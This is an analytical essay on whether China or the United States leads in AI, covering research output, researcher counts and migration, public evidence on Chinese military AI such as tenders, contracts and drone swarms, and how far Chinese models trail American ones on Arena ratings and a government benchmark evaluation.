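Universities write most AI papers, but companies build most of the leading models. In 2024 universities produced 68 percent of AI papers and companies 11.5 percent. In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 models that the research group Epoch AI considered notable, and universities produced one. Fifty of the notable models were American and 30 Chinese. (Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web page for the same report, gives 59 and 35, which is almost the same ratio.)

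Companies also publish less of their important work now. They had 19 of the 100 most cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the size of their leading models or how long they trained them. When an American company keeps a discovery secret, America's share of papers and citations falls even though its technology has improved. The United States could therefore lose ground in paper counts while its best models stayed ahead. In March 2026 the top American model still led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent on a popular ranking, despite China's large lead in papers.

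### Can research output predict later strength?

ASPI treats highly cited research as an early sign of future capability, not as a measure of which country has the better technology today. Its best example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model caused American technology stocks to fall in January 2025. The Strategist's *Could've seen it coming* argued that the surprise was avoidable. China had overtaken the United States in highly cited machine learning papers in 2017, and research had given it the people it needed to build a strong model. Several of DeepSeek's key researchers had studied at Tsinghua University, which ranked second in the world in that field, and the company's founder called the core team "all local".

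Min and colleagues found that Chinese AI researchers used to take up new topics later than Americans did. This delay had disappeared by 2018, so Chinese researchers were no longer just following American research.

*Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality* (Zhang, 2023) disputed ASPI's inference from research output to technological dominance. A frontier model requires a great deal of compute as well as good research, and publishing more papers does not supply that compute.

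DeepSeek is weaker evidence of the ASPI tracker's predictive power than it looks, because ASPI chose the example after the fact. ASPI's figures for 2019–23 put the United States slightly ahead in language processing, the field closest to DeepSeek's product. The tracker also has China leading in 69 of 74 technologies, so almost any Chinese success would seem to confirm it.

ASPI's data would allow a fairer test because they go back to 2003. ASPI (2025) reports that the United States led research in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–07 and China led in three. By 2019–23 China led in 57. If research predicts later strength, Chinese companies should now be doing best in the technologies where China took the research lead earliest.

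## China's share of AI researchers

ASPI's analysts credited DeepSeek's success to the researchers China had trained. If researchers matter that much, counting them might be a better guide to the future than counting papers. Americans gave such counts great weight in the 1950s and again in 2005, but both times the widely repeated figure compared different kinds of graduates.

### Soviet science graduates in the 1950s

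In 1955 Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, published a long study of how the Soviet Union trained its scientists and engineers. Alexander Korol, another émigré, published one from MIT two years later. (The CIA secretly funded both men's research centres.) *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) describes how carefully both men warned against comparing Soviet and American degree totals. The degrees were not equivalent, some Soviet colleges had doubtful standards, and many students studied by correspondence, with no laboratory work. Korol refused to print the two countries' figures side by side, but DeWitt printed them with a long appendix on the pitfalls. His figures seemed to show the Soviet Union graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers a year as the United States.

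Newspapers, the CIA and the Defense Department repeated the "two to three times" figure without the warnings. The physicist Hans Bethe used it in speeches, although his notes show he did not know where it came from. DeWitt also helped spread it. The Harvard Crimson's *De Witt Discusses Russian Lead in Science Students* attributes the ratio to him, along with totals of 190,000 Soviet and 90,000 American graduates a year.

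Kaiser went back to DeWitt's tables and found that the ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined. For engineering, science and mathematics combined, the Soviet advantage was only a tenth as large. In physics, which many Americans considered the most important field, the United States led by two to one.

The ratio also covered only new graduates, so it compared how fast each country was adding trained workers, not how many it had. In the mid-1950s, according to the CIA's *Scientific Manpower Resources of the USSR*, each country had about 1.2 million scientific and technical workers, but the Soviet Union had 120,000 people in research while the United States had 210,000.

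After Sputnik, supporters of federal aid to education used the supposed "manpower gap" to get the National Defense Education Act through Congress in 1958. The act provided about $1 billion, including money for some 1,750 graduate fellowships a year, when American universities awarded only 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. Kaiser compares the result to a speculative bubble. Demand for physicists collapsed when the federal government cut defence and education spending around 1970. In 1971, 1,053 physicists registered with a placement service that had 53 jobs.

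### The engineer counts of 2005

Fifty years later, politicians and journalists were quoting another set of totals, for engineers who graduated in 2004. A team at Duke University checked those totals in *Framing the Engineering Outsourcing Debate*. The recounted figures below come from Education Week (2006).

| Country | Widely quoted total | Duke recount |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70,000 | 137,400 |
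| China | 600,000 | 351,500 |
| India | 350,000 | 112,000 |

The American total included only four-year degrees from accredited engineering courses, while the Chinese and Indian totals also included two- and three-year courses, computer science and information technology. The Financial Times reported that China's education ministry had counted 644,106 graduates, of whom 292,569 had taken the shorter courses. The Duke team kept only four-year degrees and added computing graduates to the American total, nearly doubling it.

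The recount put the United States ahead of India but still behind China, by 2.6 to one instead of nearly nine to one. China's lead was also growing. *Where the Engineers Are*, the team's later article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives Chinese ministry figures that rise from 212,905 four-year degrees in 1999–2000 to 517,225 in 2004–05, while the American total rose from 108,750 to 133,854. The team called the Chinese data "suspect", partly because some provinces may have counted motor mechanics as engineers, but accepted that the increase was real. It also warned that China was racing ahead in engineering PhDs.

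The total of 351,500 graduates was a poor measure of how many could do advanced work. Chinese universities had expanded mainly by increasing class sizes, and technology companies told the team they were comfortable hiring from only 10 to 15 universities.

### Where top AI researchers study and work

The best-known count of AI researchers tries to account for quality by including only people with papers at a selective conference. MacroPolo, a now-closed research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, sampled 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, which accepted about one submission in five, and called them "top-tier". It recorded where each researcher worked and where each had earned a first degree, as a rough guide to nationality.

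*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) summarises the results. In 2019, 29 percent of the researchers had a first degree from China and 20 percent from the United States, but 59 percent worked at American institutions and only 11 percent at Chinese ones. More than half of the Chinese graduates had moved to America to study or work.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* repeated the study with authors from NeurIPS 2022. The share with a first degree from China had risen to 47 percent. The share working in China had reached 28 percent, while the share working in America had fallen to 42 percent. From this study, a journalist could accurately have reported either that China leads, because it trained nearly half of the world's top researchers, or that America leads, because it employed 50 percent more of them than China did.

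The change between the two studies matters more than either study's headline figure. In 2019, nearly all the researchers working in China had earned their undergraduate degrees there. If that was still true in 2022, the share of researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees who worked in China rose from 37 percent in 2019 to about 60 percent.

The Economist later applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, written by almost 4,000 authors. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of the researchers had started out in China. The share who had started out in America had fallen to 12 percent. Given how fast the figures for where researchers work were changing before 2022, China may well now employ more of these authors than the United States does.

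Counts with no quality test favour China even more. According to Digital Science's figures, which City AM also quotes, China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. This count measures size, as the old engineer totals did, and includes people who have published only minor work.

According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), China awards more AI-related bachelor's degrees and PhDs than the United States, but the United States "still produces a larger share of top AI researchers". This seems to contradict MacroPolo, which found far more top researchers with first degrees from China than from the United States. The most likely explanation is that the White House counted people by where they finished their training. Many researchers take a first degree in China and a doctorate in the United States, so both countries can claim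 to have produced them. Foreign citizens earn nearly half of America's AI-related PhDs.

### Migration to and from the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the Chinese researchers in MacroPolo's first sample. In 2019, 100 of them were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 still were, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. Most stayed despite visa delays, a pandemic and a series of espionage cases against Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed.

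That is good evidence that America keeps the researchers it has, but it can't show whether new ones are still coming. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that fewer are coming, because more of China's best graduates now stay at home. The next generation may also be more willing to leave. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student in Texas said that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around him were going back to China. This is only one student's impression, but 30 percent is more than twice the rate in the older group.

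Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the annual report, gives a much more alarming figure. It reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. Fortune (2026) repeated both numbers but added that more researchers were still arriving than leaving.

The chart behind these numbers shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals hardly change. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in a month and 764 leave, for a net gain of 236. If arrivals then slip to 900 and departures rise to 874, the net gain drops by 89 percent, to 26, even though arrivals fell by only 10 percent.

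Stanford HAI's full report puts the net flow of AI researchers into the United States at 324.6 at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly averages, which would mean the country gained about 3,900 researchers in 2022 and about 310 in 2025. It had 220,520 AI authors and inventors. The slowdown could do serious damage if it lasts, but one bad year changes a workforce of that size very little.

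The summary also says the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "of any country by far". The data can't support that claim, because they come from Zeki, a company whose dataset covers AI talent outside China. They do show that the United States is far ahead of India and Germany, which are next with about 50,000 each. Because the dataset excludes China, it is also a poor measure of how many people are moving between America and China.

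### DeepSeek's authors

The trackers follow people who present papers at a conference, most of whom will never work on a leading model. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied a group that had built one. They used OpenAlex, a public research database, to trace the careers of all 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers.

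They found career records for 201 of them. Of these, 111, or 55 percent, had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, most for just one year. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering 356 authors on seven papers. The share who had spent their whole careers in China was almost the same, at 53.5 percent.

The study set no cut-off for who counted as a "top" researcher. One of the papers lists 197 authors, including 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance. The career records are also unreliable, because a database that matches people by name can easily merge two researchers who share one. Such errors may explain why the American institutions in the study include a children's hospital, a drug company and a maker of fuel cells. Merging a researcher who never left China with a namesake in America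 would make the career look international, so the true home-trained share may be higher than 55 percent. But it could also be lower, because OpenAlex draws on publications and would miss a student who took a degree abroad without publishing.

Zegart and Johnston also argue that DeepSeek's team was more experienced than the press had assumed. They point out that the 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the 265 people credited on a paper about OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's core team with everyone credited on the OpenAI paper. The median for everyone at DeepSeek was 249. The two teams look broadly similar, which is still notable for a company that recruited mostly in China.

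Their conclusion about migration is weaker. They write that researchers who train in the United States "are not retained", since most of the DeepSeek authors with American experience ended up in China. But anyone who trained in America and stayed there was unlikely to be working for DeepSeek. If 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in the United States, and 870 stayed and 130 went home, a survey of Chinese companies would find only people from the 130, and could easily make it look as if everyone goes back. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in America and followed them over time, which is the right way to measure how many stay.

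### The few hundred people who build frontier models

Strong evidence shows that China has a large AI workforce, most of it trained at home. The conference samples, degree totals and DeepSeek's author lists have different weaknesses, but they all support this conclusion. The workforce still looks large when analysts count only the relevant subjects or apply a test of quality, whereas the Soviet lead of the 1950s disappeared under such checks. American policy can do little to shrink it, because cutting off access to American universities will not stop researchers who never needed them.

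These figures don't measure who builds the best models. NeurIPS accepted roughly 5,000 papers in 2025, with an average of between six and seven authors each, for a total of more than 30,000 author credits. OpenAI credited 265 people on its o1 paper, and DeepSeek named only 18 "core contributors" to its R1 model. A country could have most of the NeurIPS author credits and few of the people on teams like these, or the reverse.

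Many Chinese AI researchers work in the United States, so nationality doesn't show which country a researcher works in. In 2019, 27 percent of the top-tier researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, compared with 31 percent in the United States. Of the 87 Chinese researchers who stayed, 41 now work for American companies, more than half of them at large ones such as Google, Meta and Nvidia.

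In a group this small, a few moves can matter more than the averages. The 87 percent retention rate gives every departure equal weight, including that of Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers who went back to China. Yang earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

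## China's military AI

Military AI is harder to measure than published papers, patents or conference authors because armed forces keep most of their work secret. Since 2021, several people who worked for the Pentagon or sold to it have warned that China is overtaking the United States in military AI, and a few have said that it already leads in some areas. As evidence, they often offered complaints about the American side or information they could not share.

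### Chaillan and the "done deal"

Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in September 2021. The next month he told the Financial Times that "we have no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and called this "already a done deal". The newspaper's headline was that the United States had already lost the AI fight. Much of the argument that followed was about that headline, as Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021) noted.

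Chaillan objected to it too. "I never said we lost," he wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted in The Western Journal's *US Cybersecurity Official Resigns* (2021). He was predicting that America would have no chance in 15 years if it did not wake up. But he also wrote in the same post that China was leading in AI and cyber "NOW".

He gave plenty of evidence about the Pentagon but little about China. He said that cyber defences in some departments were at "kindergarten level" and that technology companies avoided military work. In his resignation memo, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Air Force chief software officer to resign* (2021), he complained that his office had no funding and that the services shared almost no code. According to MeriTalk, one of his main reasons for leaving was that nobody had funded the first version of a data network to connect all the services. For his claims about China, he appealed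 to secret evidence, telling The Washington Times (2021) that technology workers who despised the American military, but did not mind their companies doing business with China, "don't see the classified stuff we see".

All of Chaillan's complaints could be true without China being ahead, since the PLA might have the same problems. The Army's chief information officer, Raj Iyer, called Chaillan's claim "absolutely not true" in Breaking Defense's *‘Absolutely Not True’* (2021) and said America had "the best AI technology". He offered no measurements either, and he conceded that China was very good at using AI to control its own people. Chaillan accused him of spreading misinformation, but acknowledged in Fox News' *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch* that American companies were at the forefront of AI. Both men had a stake in the dispute. Iyer was defending his employer,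 while Verdict reported that Chaillan had founded a cybersecurity company that sold to federal agencies.

### The February 2024 symposium

In February 2024, two speakers at a symposium held by the Pentagon's AI office in Washington warned officials not to overestimate the American lead. Andrew Moore, a former Google executive then advising the military's Central Command, said that China had outperformed the biggest American cloud companies in two areas, which he refused to name, according to The Washington Times (2024). He ranked large language models, the technology behind chatbots, only fourth among his worries and did not identify the first three.

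Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI company Scale AI, did give an example. He said the best open model of its size came from a company run by Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China. This was a commercial language model, so it was evidence about China's technology industry, not its armed forces. Wang's conclusion was also milder than the warnings suggested. He said that the best frontier models were still American, and that China had "caught up" but would probably not pull ahead. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, apparently speaking at the same event, put Chinese models 18 to 24 months behind, according to ExecutiveGov. Moore was building a start-up for national security work, and Scale AI had just won a Pentagon contract to test models.

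The previous July, Wang had told Congress that the PLA spent 1 to 2 percent of its budget on AI and the Pentagon only 0.1 to 0.2 percent (Defense One, 2023). But the two budgets are very different in size. If the Pentagon's were three times as large as the PLA's, China's tenfold advantage in budget share would be a little over threefold in dollars.

### Swarms, speed and "kill webs"

More recent claims are about particular uses of AI, such as *drone swarms*, in which many drones share information and coordinate their movements with little human control. In April 2026, Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* reported a Taiwan-based analyst's view that China may have passed the United States in AI for swarms. The article also described a January 2026 test, shown on Chinese state television, in which one soldier supervised about 200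 drones.

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) argues that China puts military AI into service faster than the United States does. He writes that American defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, while Beijing has established channels for moving commercial technology into the armed forces. One of his examples is a March 2026 exercise in which a swarm of unmanned L30 boats practised patrols and interceptions off the southern city of Zhuhai. He acknowledges that he inferred how the Chinese system works from "observable indicators", because outsiders can't see inside it.

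A team at Xi'an Technological University said in 2025 that its software, built on a DeepSeek model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, according to *China’s next-generation weapons*, Calcalist's reprint of a Reuters investigation. Even if the timing is right, it does not show that the assessments were good.

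In December 2026 Senator Mike Rounds, who had drawn the Senate's attention to Chaillan's resignation five years earlier, warned about Chinese "kill webs". These networks pass data from many sensors to many weapons so that, for example, a satellite can guide a missile towards a moving ship. Rounds said China had added AI to them in the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". Trevithick (2026), in *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*, quotes him at length, but the remarks contain no figures. Rounds describes how fast China is moving without saying whether its network is better than the one the United States has long been building.

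Rounds sits on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees and may well have seen good secret evidence, but the public can't weigh it. Newspaper readers were in the same position in 1959, when Joseph Alsop cited classified intelligence as evidence of a huge Soviet missile force that never appeared.

### What the PLA asks for and buys

The best public evidence comes from the PLA's own *requests for proposals*, in which it describes what it wants to buy and invites bids. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used a language model to translate the requests and then read many of them themselves.

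The researchers found the PLA experimenting with AI for almost every kind of military task, including tracking ships and satellites, advising commanders, defending computer networks and producing fake videos. In one request, the PLA asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months. The researchers concluded that the PLA was probably trying out many cheap prototypes without expecting each one to succeed.

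A request shows what the PLA wants, but not whether anyone built it, whether it worked or whether soldiers use it. Many requests were for better ways to detect submarines, which suggests the PLA has trouble finding American ones. Treating those requests as a sign that it can already find them would repeat Team B's mistake about Soviet submarine detection. The collection also contains no classified documents or requests for major weapons. The originals are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents, so other analysts can't easily check their interpretation.

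A contract is stronger evidence, because the PLA has agreed to pay and a supplier has agreed to deliver. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study reports 16 percent.

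These contracts provide a rough check on Wang's testimony. If China's military budget were $300 billion, 1 to 2 percent would be $3 billion to $6 billion a year. The published contracts come to about $270 million a year, less than a tenth of even the lower figure. Secret contracts could account for the rest, so the notices neither support nor disprove his figure.

The notices also help test how well military-civil fusion, Beijing's strategy of enlisting civilian industry, works in practice. Americans sometimes describe the strategy as almost automatic. An article in The Cipher Brief claimed that China could put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow", while Washington would first have to pass a bill.

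McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and these companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, and some of the apparently private companies probably have hidden links to the state. Many requests also required bidders to have at least three years' experience, which excludes some start-ups. Civilian companies are clearly helping the PLA, but the researchers could not tell whether the strategy was the reason.

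### Weaknesses that Chinese officers see

Chinese military writers are less confident than the American warnings might suggest. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the articles were about using AI to speed up the *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

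The articles also described serious obstacles. The PLA lacks realistic data to train its systems, especially on underwater operations and complex air combat. Some writers proposed making up for this with simulated data. Others worried that officers did not understand AI well enough to ask it the right questions, or that an enemy could fool the software with false signals.

The PLA already worries about officers it calls the "five incapables", who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason the PLA wants AI to advise commanders. Such software might help a weak officer, but that officer would also be less likely to notice when its advice was wrong.

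The RAND researchers found conceptual discussions of coordinating many machines and speeding up battlefield decisions, but no concrete applications or results. The articles they reviewed predate the swarm demonstrations of 2026, so the PLA has probably made some progress since.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), an earlier CSET study, examined 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022. Many of the writers feared that the PLA was behind the American military in developing and using AI. They worried about sensors, data, secure communications and poor testing standards. Bresnick chose these 59 articles from a group of 130 because they discussed obstacles, so they can't show how common such pessimism was. Some of the writers may not have known about secret projects, and others may have been complaining to get more money, as Americans do. Still, censorship would tend to remove criticism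 of the PLA, which makes the remaining criticism more credible.

### Nvidia and Huawei chips

Reuters searched hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for signs of which hardware and models the PLA uses. Over two years, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with defence ties filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips, a Chinese substitute. The United States banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022, but Reuters could not tell whether the researchers' chips arrived before or after the ban.

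These figures show that researchers with military ties still used American chips, but counting patents doesn't measure how many chips they used. Nvidia said that small numbers of old, second-hand products did not "enable anything new". The PLA may also be switching to Chinese suppliers. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation who studied several hundred tenders from 2025, found more contractors claiming to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not independently confirm this.

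The choice of models was already Chinese. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

### From ambition to combat

Evidence for a military capability ranges from speeches to combat. A speech is weak evidence because ambitions are easy to state. A tender shows that a military wants something specific, and a contract shows that it is willing to pay for it. A prototype on parade proves that someone has built a machine, but not what the machine can do. A system has been fielded when ordinary units use it, and combat shows how well it works against an enemy trying to defeat it.

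| Evidence, weakest first | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ambition | A "world-class" military by mid-century, with AI at its centre | January 2026 strategy to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI |
| Tender | Robot dogs that scout in packs; control of more than 80 aircraft | A system to check that AI models work as planned |
| Contract | 2,857 published awards in 2023–24 | $200 million contract with Anthropic in 2025 |
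| Prototype | Robot "wolves" and pilotless combat aircraft on parade; swarm demonstrations | Army project on AI for units with poor communications, still in early development |
| Fielded system | AI for managing supplies in several units | Anthropic's models on classified networks; a joint command network |
| Combat | No publicly known case | Finding targets and planning strikes in the 2026 Iran war |

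The most striking Chinese examples are prototypes. At the September 2025 parade in Beijing, television announcers said the drones used AI. Sam Bresnick, one of the CSET researchers, asked in Euronews (2026) whether this meant they could choose targets or only navigate. Another analyst told Euronews that swarms made an impressive display with a fairly low risk of failure.

In March 2026, Chinese state television showed a system called Atlas launching a drone swarm from a truck. The state-owned manufacturer CETC, one of the PLA's biggest AI suppliers, later warned that looking impressive was not the same as being effective in combat, and that a swarm also had to survive, understand its surroundings and plan (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). Viewers can't tell from the broadcast how the drones would cope with jamming.

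Headlines can make a system seem more advanced than it is. International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026) describes pilots training with simulated drones, though its headline sounds as if the drones were already in service. The training is still useful preparation, and it suggests the air force expects to get the real aircraft.

The American examples are further up the scale. Chaillan had resigned partly over the unfunded data network, and Air University reports that the Pentagon announced an initial version of its joint command system in February 2024. The Anthropic contract alone was worth more than a third of the combined value of all 2,090 Chinese contracts with published prices. But the Pentagon later fell out with Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

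The Australian analyst Malcolm Davis says American and Israeli forces gave AI a key role in identifying targets and planning missions in the Iran war. That shows the software was ready enough for commanders to use, but it doesn't show how often the software was right.

China last fought a major war in 1979, so its military AI would have no combat record however good it was. The lack of one is therefore little reason to think the AI is weak. The closest China has come to real use may be in propaganda. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Beijing already uses generative AI in disinformation campaigns against Taiwan.

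### Why the two militaries are hard to compare

Both governments hide their best systems, and the public evidence is also uneven. China publishes thousands of small tenders but few reports of failure, while American officials and contractors complain openly when a programme goes wrong. Someone who compares Chinese announcements with American complaints will tend to conclude that China is ahead.

A military needs more than a good AI model to gain a new capability. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most programmes stall after the prototype, before they produce something troops can trust. They need clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may use them and connections to old equipment. Many rely on an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

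The PLA is trying to make up for its inexperience by studying the war in Ukraine. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how it turns lessons from the drone fighting there into training, purchases and new units. Writers in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, have argued that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command, and pointed to Delta, a Ukrainian system that supports front-line commanders. But American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let junior officers make front-line decisions, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). If they are right, the PLA could react slowly even with excellent software.

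### Where China may be ahead

The strongest case for a Chinese lead is in cheap drones and swarms. China dominates the world market for commercial drones, so it can produce military ones in large numbers. It has also shown one soldier supervising about 200 drones. In 2025 the United States was still planning to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of the year, partly to offset China's advantage in numbers. In a long war over Taiwan, the side that could replace its losses faster might win even if its software was slightly worse.

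Public evidence that China leads in drone manufacturing is stronger than evidence that it leads in the AI that controls drone swarms. The demonstrations show that Chinese engineers can launch and supervise many drones, but not that the drones can fight together against a capable enemy.

The argument about speed has a similar weakness, because it compares different kinds of work. The Chinese deadlines of three to six months are for small projects, many of them probably prototypes, while the American figure of five to ten years is for whole defence programmes. A fair test would compare how long each country takes to get similar software from a first contract into ordinary units. These figures don't prove that China is faster, though it may be, since it tries many cheap ideas at once.

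China probably leads in using AI to watch its own population, as Iyer conceded. Some of the same tools could help the PLA identify people or guard bases. They would be less useful for finding a submarine or coordinating an air attack.

### The case for an overall American lead

The United States has used AI in a major war, while China has no known experience using it in combat. American forces also have more officers who have seen combat and can judge whether an AI system's recommendation makes sense. Witnesses at a 2023 congressional hearing said the PLA did not produce military data on the same scale as the Pentagon, according to AFCEA's *AI*. The PLA's own researchers name a lack of data as one of their main problems.

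Experts in China make a similar judgment. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Defense News that the open Chinese literature was "frank" that China could not yet close the overall gap in military AI. This assessment is more persuasive than an American official's assurance, because Chinese authors have little to gain from making the American military look good.

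The United States could lead in military AI overall while China leads in drones, and the overall lead may not last. Probasco and colleagues warn that having the best commercial models will not ensure that the American military uses AI better than the PLA does. Wang and colleagues at RAND suggest watching Chinese exercises and whether new unmanned systems reach ordinary units. If those units regularly used swarms and practised against jamming, that would be much better evidence of a Chinese lead than displays at military parades.

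## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Armed forces hide their systems, but most AI models are on sale or free to download, so outsiders can give Chinese and American models the same tests. In spring 2026, two comparisons seemed to contradict each other. Stanford HAI reported in April that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, and that the gap had "effectively closed". On 1 May the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

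Both figures can be right because the 2.7 percent gap reflects which models' answers people prefer, while the eight-month gap is how long ago American models could do tasks as hard as those Chinese models can do now.

### What 2.7 percent means

The 2.7 percent comes from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Arena turns the votes into an *Elo rating*, a kind of score borrowed from chess, whose differences convert into odds. If two models are d points apart,

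odds that the higher-rated model wins = 10^(d/400),

so 400 points mean ten to one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464. A difference of 39 points gives odds of 1.25 to one. Leaving out ties, voters would prefer Claude about 56 percent of the time.

The 2.7 percent is 39 divided by 1,464, and it has no clear meaning because an Elo scale has no true zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, Claude would still win 56 percent of the votes, but the 2.7 percent would shrink to 1.6 percent. The Next Web made the figure look more dramatic by comparing it with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, which were differences in benchmark scores, a different unit.

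The 39-point gap is more informative when converted into time. The top American rating on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points equal about five months of American progress. This estimate is rough because ratings don't rise steadily, but it is much closer to CAISI's eight months than "2.7 percent" suggests.

Arena is also an imperfect measure of ability, because both models can handle many everyday questions and voters can't always tell which answer to a hard question is correct. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that models may rank high on Arena partly because companies have adapted them to the site.

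### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not select them based on where the Chinese model did badly. Two of the nine used questions that were not public. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test, CAISI used puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen. Private questions guard against *contamination*, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data and the model scores well without being able to solve new ones.

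To combine the results, CAISI used a form of *item response theory* (IRT), a statistical method from exam research that estimates ability and question difficulty together from right and wrong answers. The models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to find the abilities and difficulties that best matched all the results. The method can compare models tested on different benchmarks, since solving a third of a hard benchmark may show as much ability as solving nearly all of an easy one.

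CAISI reports the abilities as Elo ratings, with one unit of θ worth about 174 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are higher than V4's by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, θ − δ is zero for GPT-5.5 and −2.65 for V4. Since σ(−2.65) is 0.066, V4 solves the same task about 7 percent of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the factor between about 11 and 18.

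CAISI then expressed the gap in months. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so V4's *capability lag* was about eight months. Capability lag is the time since the leading side first reached the trailing side's current level.

The two reports also compared different models, but that explains only part of the contrast. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, after Stanford HAI had taken its figures from Arena. CAISI rated Claude Opus 4.6, Arena's leader in March, at 999, which is still 199 points above V4, or odds of about three to one.

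### Where the gap is visible

The scores behind CAISI's ratings, in percent, show how much depends on the test.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
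| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

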